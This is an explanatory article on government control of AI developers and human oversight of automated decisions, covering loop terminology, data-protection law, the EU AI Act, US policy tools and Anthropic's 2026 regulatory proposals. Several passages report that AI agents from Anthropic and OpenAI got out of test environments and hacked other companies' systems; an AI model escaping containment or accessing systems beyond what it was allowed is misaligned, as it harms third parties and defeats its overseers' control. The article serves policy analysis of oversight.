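# State Control of AI Systems and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions

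## What state control and human oversight mean

State control of AI is a government's legal or practical power to decide whether and how anyone builds, releases or uses an AI system. Human oversight is the set of arrangements that let a person understand, question, overrule or stop an automated system. Both ideas concern automated decisions, which are decisions about a person, or actions in the world, that a computer system makes or largely determines. The system need not use AI. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers programs that follow fixed rules as well as those that learn from data.

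State control is about which organisation has power over an AI system, and human oversight is about whether a person checks the system's output. Politicians and diplomats often pair the claim that governments should have the final say over advanced AI with the claim that a person should be able to review and overrule a machine's decisions. A system can have both state control and human oversight, either one alone, or neither, and there are ordinary examples of each.

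| | A person reviews the output | No person reviews each output |
|---|---|---|
| A government controls the system | A police program scores suspects' risk of reoffending, and officers decide what to do with them | A naval gun finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself |
| A private company controls the system | Inspectors reject faulty goods from an automated production line | A bank's program assesses loan applications with no employee involved |

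The police program is HART, which Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk. The gun is the US Navy's Phalanx, which was first installed on a ship in 1980, according to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early and influential case against autonomous weapons. The bank example comes from *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), which raises the possibility that an applicant could be pleased with a loan offer even though the program ignored some fact about the applicant's life and offered worse terms than the applicant deserved.

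State control and human oversight can change independently. If a government nationalised that bank, the loan program would still run without anyone reading the applications. The Phalanx already belongs to the state, and if the navy gave a sailor its only firing button, a person would decide when to fire but the gun's ownership would not change.

The table simplifies state control, which is a matter of degree. A government has some power even over a bank's loan program, because the bank works under banking and data protection law. A place in the left-hand column also does not guarantee that the review is any good. Durham's officers made the final decisions, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the program's recommendation.

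### The chain of authority

An argument about democracy connects the two claims. The public elects a legislature, which passes laws and gives an agency the power to apply them. The agency instructs its officials, and automation adds a final step in which an official uses a system. As authority passes down this chain, an identifiable person or body at each point must explain decisions to those above, answer for them and put them right. Political scientists have long studied the human part of the chain. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a comparison of 17 West European countries since 1945, follows power from voters to parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants.

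Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that a public agency is legitimate only so far as people can trust it to pursue the goals their elected representatives set. An AI system should therefore be a tool within human lines of accountability. The case for state control relies mostly on the upper links in this chain of accountability, and the case for human oversight on the lowest. A minister who claims the final say over AI in the public's name needs every link, but each lacks something different.

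If the link between the public and the legislature fails, the state may still control its AI systems tightly, but the public has no say in what the control is for. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* describes governments that seek control over domestic AI systems, training data and computing infrastructure, a goal that many of them call AI sovereignty. In China and Vietnam, official rules require chatbots to follow the Communist Party line on sensitive topics. These rules are clearly a form of state control, and citizens who dislike them have very little power to change them.

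A law's purpose can get lost when a legislature delegates power to an agency. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) explains that US law requires the legislature to give the agency an "intelligible principle", not just authority. Without one, the agency chooses its own ends, and no one can show that a system departs from the law's purpose. Courts can only partly remedy this, because judges often lack the background to assess the substance of an agency's decision. Administrative law compensates by requiring procedures, such as hearing from the people a new rule will affect.

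The link between agency and official depends on officials caring about their jobs. Schmitz and Bryson, following the sociologist Max Weber, describe a bargain in which officials give up much of their personal discretion in exchange for security and little blame so long as they follow the rules. Promotion, dismissal and the threat of prison enforce the bargain, and none of these works on software. When an agency can no longer trace a decision to someone it could reward or punish, responsibility is lost, and Schmitz and Bryson call such a structure an "ethics sink". They attribute these sinks to the design of the institution and its technology, and deny that AI makes them inevitable. They also value officials for more than obedience, since it takes a person with convictions to question an instruction or blow the whistle.

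If the last link fails, an official is nominally responsible for a decision they cannot explain or change, and the person affected has nobody to persuade. A private company is often part of the chain too. An organisation that builds an AI system is usually called a *developer*, and one that uses it in its own work is called a *deployer*. A government agency is typically only the deployer. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) treats this as a principal-agent problem, the economist's term for relying on someone whom one cannot fully watch. Developers fix many of a system's parameters before the agency sees it, and standard products and shared infrastructure limit what the agency can alter later. The supplier may also go bankrupt or lose interest, and Schmitz and Bryson warn that a system on which a government depends could be used to blackmail it.

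Private deployers operate under a different chain of authority. A bank's loan officer answers to managers and owners, and the legislature governs the officer's work only through general law. The officer's review may protect the applicant well, but it does not carry out voters' decisions.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussion of the last link borrows a vocabulary that is also standard for robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch gave the definitions in 2012:

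- With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command.
- With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it.
- With the human out of the loop, it does both with no human input at all.

The terms also apply fairly well to civilian decisions. A caseworker is in the loop if they must approve every benefit refusal before it takes effect, and on the loop if they watch refusals go out and can intervene. An overseer in either position overrides the system by replacing its output with a different decision.

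A single machine can move between the categories. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot, tested along the border with North Korea from 2010, detects people by heat and motion and alerts a command centre, where a soldier decides whether to fire. That puts a human in the loop, but an engineering journal reported that the robot also had an automatic mode in which it could make the decision itself.

The time an operator has to intervene matters as much as their position in the loop. Peter W. Singer, who writes about robotic warfare, estimates that the operator of the US Army's C-RAM, a land version of the Phalanx, has about half a second to veto a shot. Few operators are willing to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Human Rights Watch classed some on-the-loop weapons as fully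 autonomous because it considered their supervision so limited that it amounted to none. The EDPS draws a similar distinction for civilian systems, calling oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the decisions and is not a mere formality, and "effective" when it has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm.

### Control and oversight

The loop terms describe where a person stands, but not what the person is there to do. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) find that laws and standards use "control" and "oversight" almost interchangeably, and they distinguish the two by purpose and timing. They define control as technical or operational measures, applied before or during a system's operation, that aim to prevent failures. Oversight is either review after the event or a matter of policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures,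 repair them, or create incentives to avoid future ones.

The electronics that govern a car's fuel injection use pure control. They work too fast for a person to follow, so engineers set strict limits in advance and the system enforces them. Appeals against automated decisions, liability for damage and accident reporting are all forms of oversight. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, is also oversight even though it happens before release, because somebody must then apply a control to remove the faults. This is why Manheim and Homewood hold that oversight can prevent harm only where control is also available.

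Control requires either limits that someone can define beforehand or a person who can judge in real time. Defining limits beforehand requires a well-understood system and enough feedback from it. Oversight requires, above all, the ability to notice that something went wrong. For oversight to do more than provide lessons for the future, it must also be possible to repair the damage. A bank that discovers a fraud the next morning can often still reverse the payment, but an army cannot undo a mistaken strike.

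The boundary between oversight and control is less clear than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood use the term "active oversight" for a person who monitors a running system, and treat the moment that person steps in as oversight that triggers control. They also show that whether someone counts as overseeing a system depends on what the system includes. The factory inspectors in the table oversee the production line if the system is the line alone. If the system also includes the inspectors, they are humans in the loop, even though their work is the same. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice of definition to management, but say it is more than a matter of words because it can affect how the factory manages the process.

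Political language uses both terms more broadly than Manheim and Homewood do. Laws and diplomatic texts generally use "human oversight" to cover a person who stops a system in mid-operation as well as one who reviews it afterwards. "State control" is wider still. Manheim and Homewood exclude governance from control, so a regulator that inspects a developer and fines it is, in their terms, an overseer. But the political phrase uses an older sense of control, which they also quote from the study of corporations, as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". A government that can forbid the release of a model has that capacity.

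### From the French data law to AI agents

The French data protection law of 1978 already contained both ideas. Its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Administrators and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for such a judgment. The law also gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

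The same law set up a national commission of 17 members, which took instructions from no authority. A public body that wanted to process personal data by computer generally needed a formal regulation and the commission's prior opinion. If the opinion was unfavourable, the body could go ahead only under a decree approved by the Conseil d'État, the state's highest legal adviser. Private firms faced a lighter check, since they generally only had to file a declaration and could start once they had the receipt. The commission could inspect both public and private systems on site, and in exceptional circumstances could order security measures as drastic as destroying the data carriers.

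The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the rule about human judgment to all member states. Article 15 required them to give everyone the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or otherwise significant effects if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for instance their creditworthiness or performance at work. Bygrave traces the provision to the French law and quotes the European Commission, which argued that institutions that judged people by their "data shadow" alone would deprive them of any influence over the outcome, and that a seemingly objective result might tempt an official into "abdicating his own responsibilities".

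The rule's scope depended largely on the word "solely". If read strictly, the rule would cover no decisions, because people write the programs. Bygrave proposed that a decision is solely automated when no person actively assesses the result before it becomes final, even if a person signs it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive, keeps the word.

Autonomous weapons brought human oversight into diplomacy. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was launched in April 2013, and on 30 May states discussed these weapons at the UN Human Rights Council, their first discussion of the subject in an international forum. Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, had proposed a moratorium. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the disarmament group Article 36, reports that only the United Kingdom, of the 24 states that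 took part, rejected it. Campaigners at a side event called for "meaningful human control", by which they meant that a person's part in a decision should be real and not nominal. In November, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. State control was hardly at issue, because the weapons belong to armies.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard agreed between governments. The OECD originally asked those who build and run AI to provide safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". In 2024 it replaced this phrase with "human agency and oversight" and added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. A separate section contains recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding,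 skills and regulation, none of which gives governments a final say over which systems may exist.

By late 2026 both claims had become more pressing and harder to satisfy. The strongest models now work as AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with many steps on their own, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A person can read each answer from a chatbot, but nobody reviews each step an agent takes across several systems. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) warns that findings about accountability for chatbots do not transfer to such agents. Government agencies are starting to use AI in their daily work, while a few companies build the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. An official can now be responsible for a day's work that nobody watched, done by a system that the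 government did not build and does not fully control.

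## How a government can control an AI developer

A government that did not build the AI it depends on can still try to control the company that did. The means range from accepting the company's promises to taking over the company. They are usually ranked by how much of the developer's freedom they take away, but a government can use a stronger one without first trying the weaker ones. The United States, for example, strictly controls chip exports but has no general federal requirement that developers let anyone test their models. Most examples below are American because most frontier developers are, although the European Union and China have gone further in reviewing models that reach the public.

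### Promises and publication

A voluntary pledge is the weakest means of control. President Donald Trump signed one with six executives at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists them as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

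The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and form a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors. They also agreed to try to stop their tools from hacking or otherwise entering technical systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

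Listed companies already check their accounts in much this way, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But the law backs financial auditing with public accounting standards, a regulator that inspects auditors, and possible prison terms for executives who knowingly certify false accounts. The accord adopts a similar arrangement without that legal backing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls its provision for audits a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although her company sells accredited AI assessments and she would gain from a stricter rule.

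The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." In principle, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could treat a broken public promise as deception, but wording as broad as "robust" makes a breach hard to prove. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time".

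There is reason to doubt that the White House would press the companies hard. MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, received some of its biggest personal donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million, according to The Straits Times. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The companies now have senior officials to deal with, but the announcement does not create a duty that a court could enforce.

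Disclosure is a little stronger because a law requires it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law exactly a year before the accord. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state's emergency office about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

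SB 53 also makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own published plan. But the company writes the plan, and a cautious company will write one that is easy to follow. The law gives California no power to stop a model whose published risks look alarming. Disclosure works mainly through other people, such as customers, journalists, courts and legislators, who may not act on what they read.

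### Testing, and the power to refuse

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made outside review compulsory. He requested unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to put safety plans in place, give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

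Cruz said he shared the concern about safety but thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily during a race with China. Brian Schatz, who sponsored the bill with Warner, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock-market listings in history would regulate themselves rather than maximise their value. The division was not purely partisan. Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote the same day that models should go through mandatory national security tests before deployment.

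Compulsory testing has two common weaknesses. Testers may miss a danger, especially if the developer chooses what they see and how long they have. Even if they find one, the developer can still release the system unless somebody has the power to block the release.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had such a power since 2 August 2026. It comes from the AI Act, which had already placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models a year earlier. They must keep technical documentation, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations. Developers of models that do pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission enforces these duties in stages:

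1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these do not settle whether the developer complies, or if there is reason to suspect a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer must give access, which can extend to source code.
3. It can require the developer to comply or to reduce a risk, and can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market.
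4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act, refusing access or ignoring a required measure. The developer can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

The €15 million fine would matter most to a small developer, while a large one would worry more about losing access to the European market. Neither threat prevents a developer from building a model. The Commission does not approve models before release, so it has to respond to a dangerous model after it is on sale. If the developer keeps the model out of Europe, the Commission has very little power over it.

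The first serious test of these powers may come from the incidents that preceded the White House accord. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. Since the exemption ends when a model goes on sale, the outcome may depend largely on whether the agents ran on models that customers could already buy. If the exemption is read broadly, the Act would not apply to a developer whose tests caused damage outside its laboratory.

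China checks generative AI services before they reach the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers such a service to people in mainland China must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that covers almost any public chatbot. The CAC's provincial branch examines the application before the national office does. The filing works much like a licence, because a company cannot lawfully launch without it. An app that only calls a model another company has already filed goes through a lighter registration.

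For the assessment, a national standard in force since November 2025 requires the company to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones. The first group of risks concerns violations of "core socialist values", so the party line on sensitive topics is part of the test that engineers must get the model to pass. If a service breaks the rules, the CAC can order corrections or suspend it, and cybersecurity and data laws add fines.

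The Chinese system is stricter than the European one about what a chatbot may tell the public, but it regulates model capabilities much less. The 2023 measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they would not cover an agent that escaped during an internal test in Shenzhen. A European developer might claim an exemption from European rules on roughly the same grounds.

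Power over a training run would close this gap by letting a government step in before a dangerous model existed. Officials would then have to judge the model from forecasts and from tests of unfinished versions. American law gives no agency a general power of this kind.

### Buying, exporting and giving orders

A government can also use its position as a customer to set conditions in its contracts, without passing a law for the whole industry. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told US agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Contracts must require suppliers to follow these principles, and if an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke those terms, it can charge the supplier the cost of removing the system. Procurement is attractive to an administration because it is quick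 and can change how a product behaves for everyone if the supplier does not want to maintain a separate government version.

Control through contract terms fails if the developer can do without the government's business. A company with hundreds of millions of private users can refuse the terms and lose the contract, unless the government makes refusal more damaging, as the Pentagon did in 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Contract terms also apply only to the uses the contract covers, so they have no effect on a model the company never sells to the government.

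Export controls apply even to companies that have no government contract. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company needs a licence if the item, the destination or the buyer is on the control lists, and wilful violations can bring fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Since October 2022 these rules have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it) of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration abandoned that extension in May 2025.

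Export controls restrict who can get the technology abroad. An American developer can comply with all of them and still train and release whatever it likes at home. Foreign companies can get around the controls by using smuggled chips or renting computing power in a third country. Developers often favour the controls because these hold back their foreign rivals. Amodei wants the United States to keep them in place and supports three bills to tighten them.

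Title I of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law of 1950, lets the US president require a company to accept a contract that is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and to fill it before its other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. In practice, an agency uses the priority power by placing a "rated" order. A company that wilfully refuses one faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If a company has to break another contract to obey, the Act protects it from liability.

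An order for computing time fits this scheme easily, because data centres sell computing time and the government would be moving to the front of the queue. An order to change a model is much harder to fit. The regulations let a company reject a rated order for an item that it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. A developer could argue that it has never supplied a model without safeguards, and that its usage policy is one of its usual terms. The government could answer that it is buying the same model under different conditions. Congress wrote the Act with steel and aircraft parts in mind, and the text does not settle this dispute.

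A separate part of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from industry. President Joe Biden used it in October 2023 to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as a president can do with any control that rests on presidential power alone. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

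### Shares and ownership

A government that owns part of a developer can influence it from inside, but how much depends on the terms. In two American deals from 2025, the larger stake gave the government much less control. In August the federal government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it grant money that Congress had already set aside for the industry. It got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier it had approved the sale of US Steel to a Japanese company in return for a single "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad.

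If the purpose of a federal stake in an AI developer were safety, the stake would need to include terms about AI, such as a veto over releases or the right to place an inspector in the company. Ordinary shares might achieve little. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through a special class of stock, so the government could buy many shares and still be outvoted. A stake also gives the government a financial interest in the company's growth, which may make it more reluctant to regulate the company.

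Nationalisation transfers ownership of a developer to the state. An American president cannot ordinarily do this alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Congress could pass a law to nationalise an AI developer, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners just compensation, and the leading developers are among the most expensive companies in the world. The government would also need to retain the staff, since researchers could resign even if it acquired the buildings, chips and model weights.

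| Means | Who acts, and on what basis | What triggers it | What the developer must do | Penalty | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | President and companies; no statute | Political pressure | Keep its promise | None | Vague terms that nobody can enforce |
| Disclosure | State attorney general; California's SB 53 | Size of model and company; incidents | Publish plans and reports, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | Cannot stop a model |
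| Mandatory testing | Proposed AI Safety Board; Warner's bill | A planned release | Give access 45 days before, report incidents | Depends on a law that has not passed | Testers may miss dangers |
| Blocking a release | European Commission; AI Act | Breach or systemic risk | Reduce the risk, restrict or withdraw the model | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Acts after release, exempts research |
| Blocking a training run | No US agency yet | Capability without matching safeguards, in Amodei's proposal | Wait, or add safeguards | Not yet settled | Officials must judge an unfinished model |
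| Procurement terms | Government agencies; contract | A purchase | Meet the terms | Loss of contract, removal costs | Developer can refuse the business |
| Export controls | Commerce Department; 2018 Act | A controlled export | Obtain a licence | Up to $1 million and 20 years | Leaves domestic use alone |
| Compulsory orders | President; Defense Production Act | Needs of national defence | Fill government orders first | Up to $10,000 and one year | Unclear power to change a product |
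| Equity stake | Government as shareholder; purchase or deal | Negotiation, often over aid or approval | Respect the rights attached to the shares | Ordinary company law | Shares may carry no control |
| Nationalisation | Congress; new statute and compensation | Emergency or political decision | Hand over the company | Seizure | Cost, and staff who leave |

### Anthropic's proposals

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic asked for several of these controls, and then for more. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have required outside evaluators to hold a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws.

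Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Much of the weakness comes from the word "imminent". A model that could help someone build a biological weapon may be dangerous for months before anyone tries, and the developer has the best evidence about it. A court would, however, protect developers from an administration that wanted to block a model for political reasons, and Cruz had asked for judges two weeks earlier. Anthropic conceded that the wording of the part that overrode state laws was imprecise and said it would rewrite it.

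Six weeks later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a considerably tougher law. He wants it to contain five elements:

- **Risk assessments.** Developers would assess every frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as at release, because a thief can steal an internal model and it can malfunction like any other.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. The government could block a release or an internal training run through a defined administrative process.
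- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with access like that of an employee would work inside the companies and check whether safety practices match the company's description of them.
- **A speed limit.** A developer would have to wait before it used a new frontier model to help build the next. This is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which each model builds a better one without human guidance.
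- **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency would hold back any model that reached a set level of capability without safety and security measures to match.

Much of the detail comes from a summary in *AI* by the technology commentator Parekh (2026), who compares the embedded evaluators to the examiners that bank supervisors keep on site. He also notes that, with the second and fifth elements combined, a government agency could stop a company from training a model at all, even without an imminent risk, which is close to requiring a licence to train. The October draft would have required a judge and an emergency for a much smaller intervention.

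The two proposals also differ on state law. Amodei now writes that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He adds that compliance should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes by not taking reasonable care.

Anthropic has begun to apply parts of the plan to itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh points out, so Anthropic's own wait is at most about a quarter as long. Amodei partly explains the gap when he writes that American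 frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits three months by itself may lose its lead, but a law would delay its American rivals too. This is the best argument for replacing pledges with statutes, and it applies equally to the White House accord.

Critics disagree about whether the plan requires too much or too little. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Large developers could certainly handle examiners and waiting periods more easily than newcomers could, but most newcomers would be exempt because the rules would apply only to frontier AI. A company seeking protection would also be unlikely to insist on keeping its full liability in court. The charge fits the October draft better, because that draft would have overridden state laws and spared Anthropic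 some regulation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but thinks Amodei's essay merely asserts that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If that is wrong, a law built on it would improve companies' paperwork but still let them move too fast. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's safety practices, which other companies are meant to copy, "woefully inadequate", and thinks the company speeds up the race by trying to lead it.

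The most common objection to slowing American AI companies is that Chinese ones would overtake them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that US rules would slow China as well. Chinese developers learn partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones, and they could also steal American methods and model weights. Less advanced American models would give them less to copy or steal. This argument is plausible as long as Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, but it gives little evidence of how fast Chinese developers would advance by themselves, which an opponent of the policy would want to know.

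OpenAI took a different view of who should enforce restraint. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Brockman published one calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with developers raising the limits only as safeguards prove effective. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. But as Parekh observes, OpenAI's essay includes no role for government, waiting period or means of enforcement, so for now its proposal counts as a pledge.

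### Soft nationalisation

*Soft nationalisation* is a gradual increase in government control over a company without full ownership. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis proposed it in 2024 as a forecast for American AI. They expected national security concerns to grow as the models did, and the government to add controls one at a time, each in response to the most pressing concern. It would become hard to tell whether the government was regulating a company or running it. They thought full ownership was unlikely because the industry was too large, expensive and widely spread to combine into one government project, and they expected the government to try it only as a last resort.

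The events of 2026 support Cheng and Katzke's prediction about ownership. The US government used a pledge, contract terms and a supply-chain designation, but did not take over any developer. The appointment of the head of national intelligence to lead the Super Intelligence Force also suggests that the White House sees advanced AI partly as a security matter, as Cheng and Katzke expected.

The forecast of steady escalation did much worse. Agents from two leading developers hacked into other companies, a very clear trigger for escalation under the model, but the White House responded with an accord that has no penalty. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. The harshest step of the year, against Anthropic, came from a dispute over contract terms and pushed the company away from government work, whereas the model predicts that the state will pull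 developers closer. The model also predicts that the government will demand control from reluctant companies, but by November the chief executive of a leading developer was asking Congress for an agency that could stop his own training runs, while the president preferred self-policing.

Proposals for federal equity stakes are harder to classify. On terms like Intel's, a stake would give the public a share of the profits but barely affect the developer's decisions, so it would hardly count as control. A golden share with a veto over releases would be a clear case of soft nationalisation, even if the government paid nothing for it. The amount of stock the government owns is therefore weak evidence of whether the soft nationalisation model is right.

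Secrecy complicates any such test. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reports that a week after the accord, congressional Democrats were still pressing the White House about an AI framework it had not published. If officials and companies settle matters in private, government control may increase without any event that an outsider could count.

Public opinion and the election results favour firmer rules. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow development. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill for the session that begins in January. To become law, the bill will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

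## Why governments might claim the final say over advanced AI

A government has the final say over an AI system if it can overrule the system's developer. People who want governments to have that power rely on four arguments: legitimacy, harm that no company could pay for, concentrated private power, and national security. Most combine several of these, although each justifies different means of control. For example, a good reason to let a government forbid a model's release may not justify government ownership of the company.

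### Legitimacy

1. A decision that exposes a whole population to serious risk without its consent needs the authority of an institution that answers to that population.
2. Developers of advanced AI make such decisions when they choose what to train and release.
3. Developers answer to their owners, not to the public.
4. Therefore a public institution should have the final say over those decisions.

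However, advanced AI puts people all over the world at risk, and no government answers to all of them. Many governments do not answer even to their own citizens. If a model trained in California helped someone start a pandemic, people in Kenya would suffer too, and they cannot vote out an American president any more than they can dismiss a chief executive.

A defender can reply that some accountability is better than none. Voters can remove at least some of the officials responsible for a public decision, and other states can protect their residents by banning a model at home. That is enough to justify a government's power to forbid a model within its own borders, but deciding for the rest of the world would take an agreement between states.

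In *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, defends a version of this argument. She compares AI with medicines and bridges, which companies must show are safe before the public uses them. She wrote after the Pentagon had penalised Anthropic for insisting on limits on military use. Ramos thinks public safeguards have already failed if citizens depend on a company to insist on basic ethical limits, whatever the company's motives.

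Legitimacy also depends on how a government uses its power. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls. A rule about foreign access therefore stopped American customers too. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says that cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision on Fable 5, and that the government gave no evidence for its concern. The public could not tell who had decided or by what standard, which makes this a poor example of public authority even if the decision was right.

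The argument therefore supports a legal power to forbid and enough disclosure for the public to judge how officials use it, but it does not by itself support ownership. A drug regulator can reject a medicine without owning the manufacturer, and would be less credible if it owned one. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, similarly argues that the state should be a referee and not the main player. He was responding to the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who had argued for nationalising parts of the industry.

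### Harm that a company cannot pay for

1. A company has a financial reason to prevent harm only up to the amount it could lose.
2. Advanced AI could cause harm far greater than everything its developer owns.
3. Private insurers will not cover the difference.
4. Therefore developers will spend too little on safety unless a government makes them spend more.

Economists call someone *judgment-proof* if they could not pay for all the harm they might cause, because a court's judgment against them would recover only part of the loss. For example, a hypothetical developer with $500 billion in assets would be judgment-proof if it released a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm.

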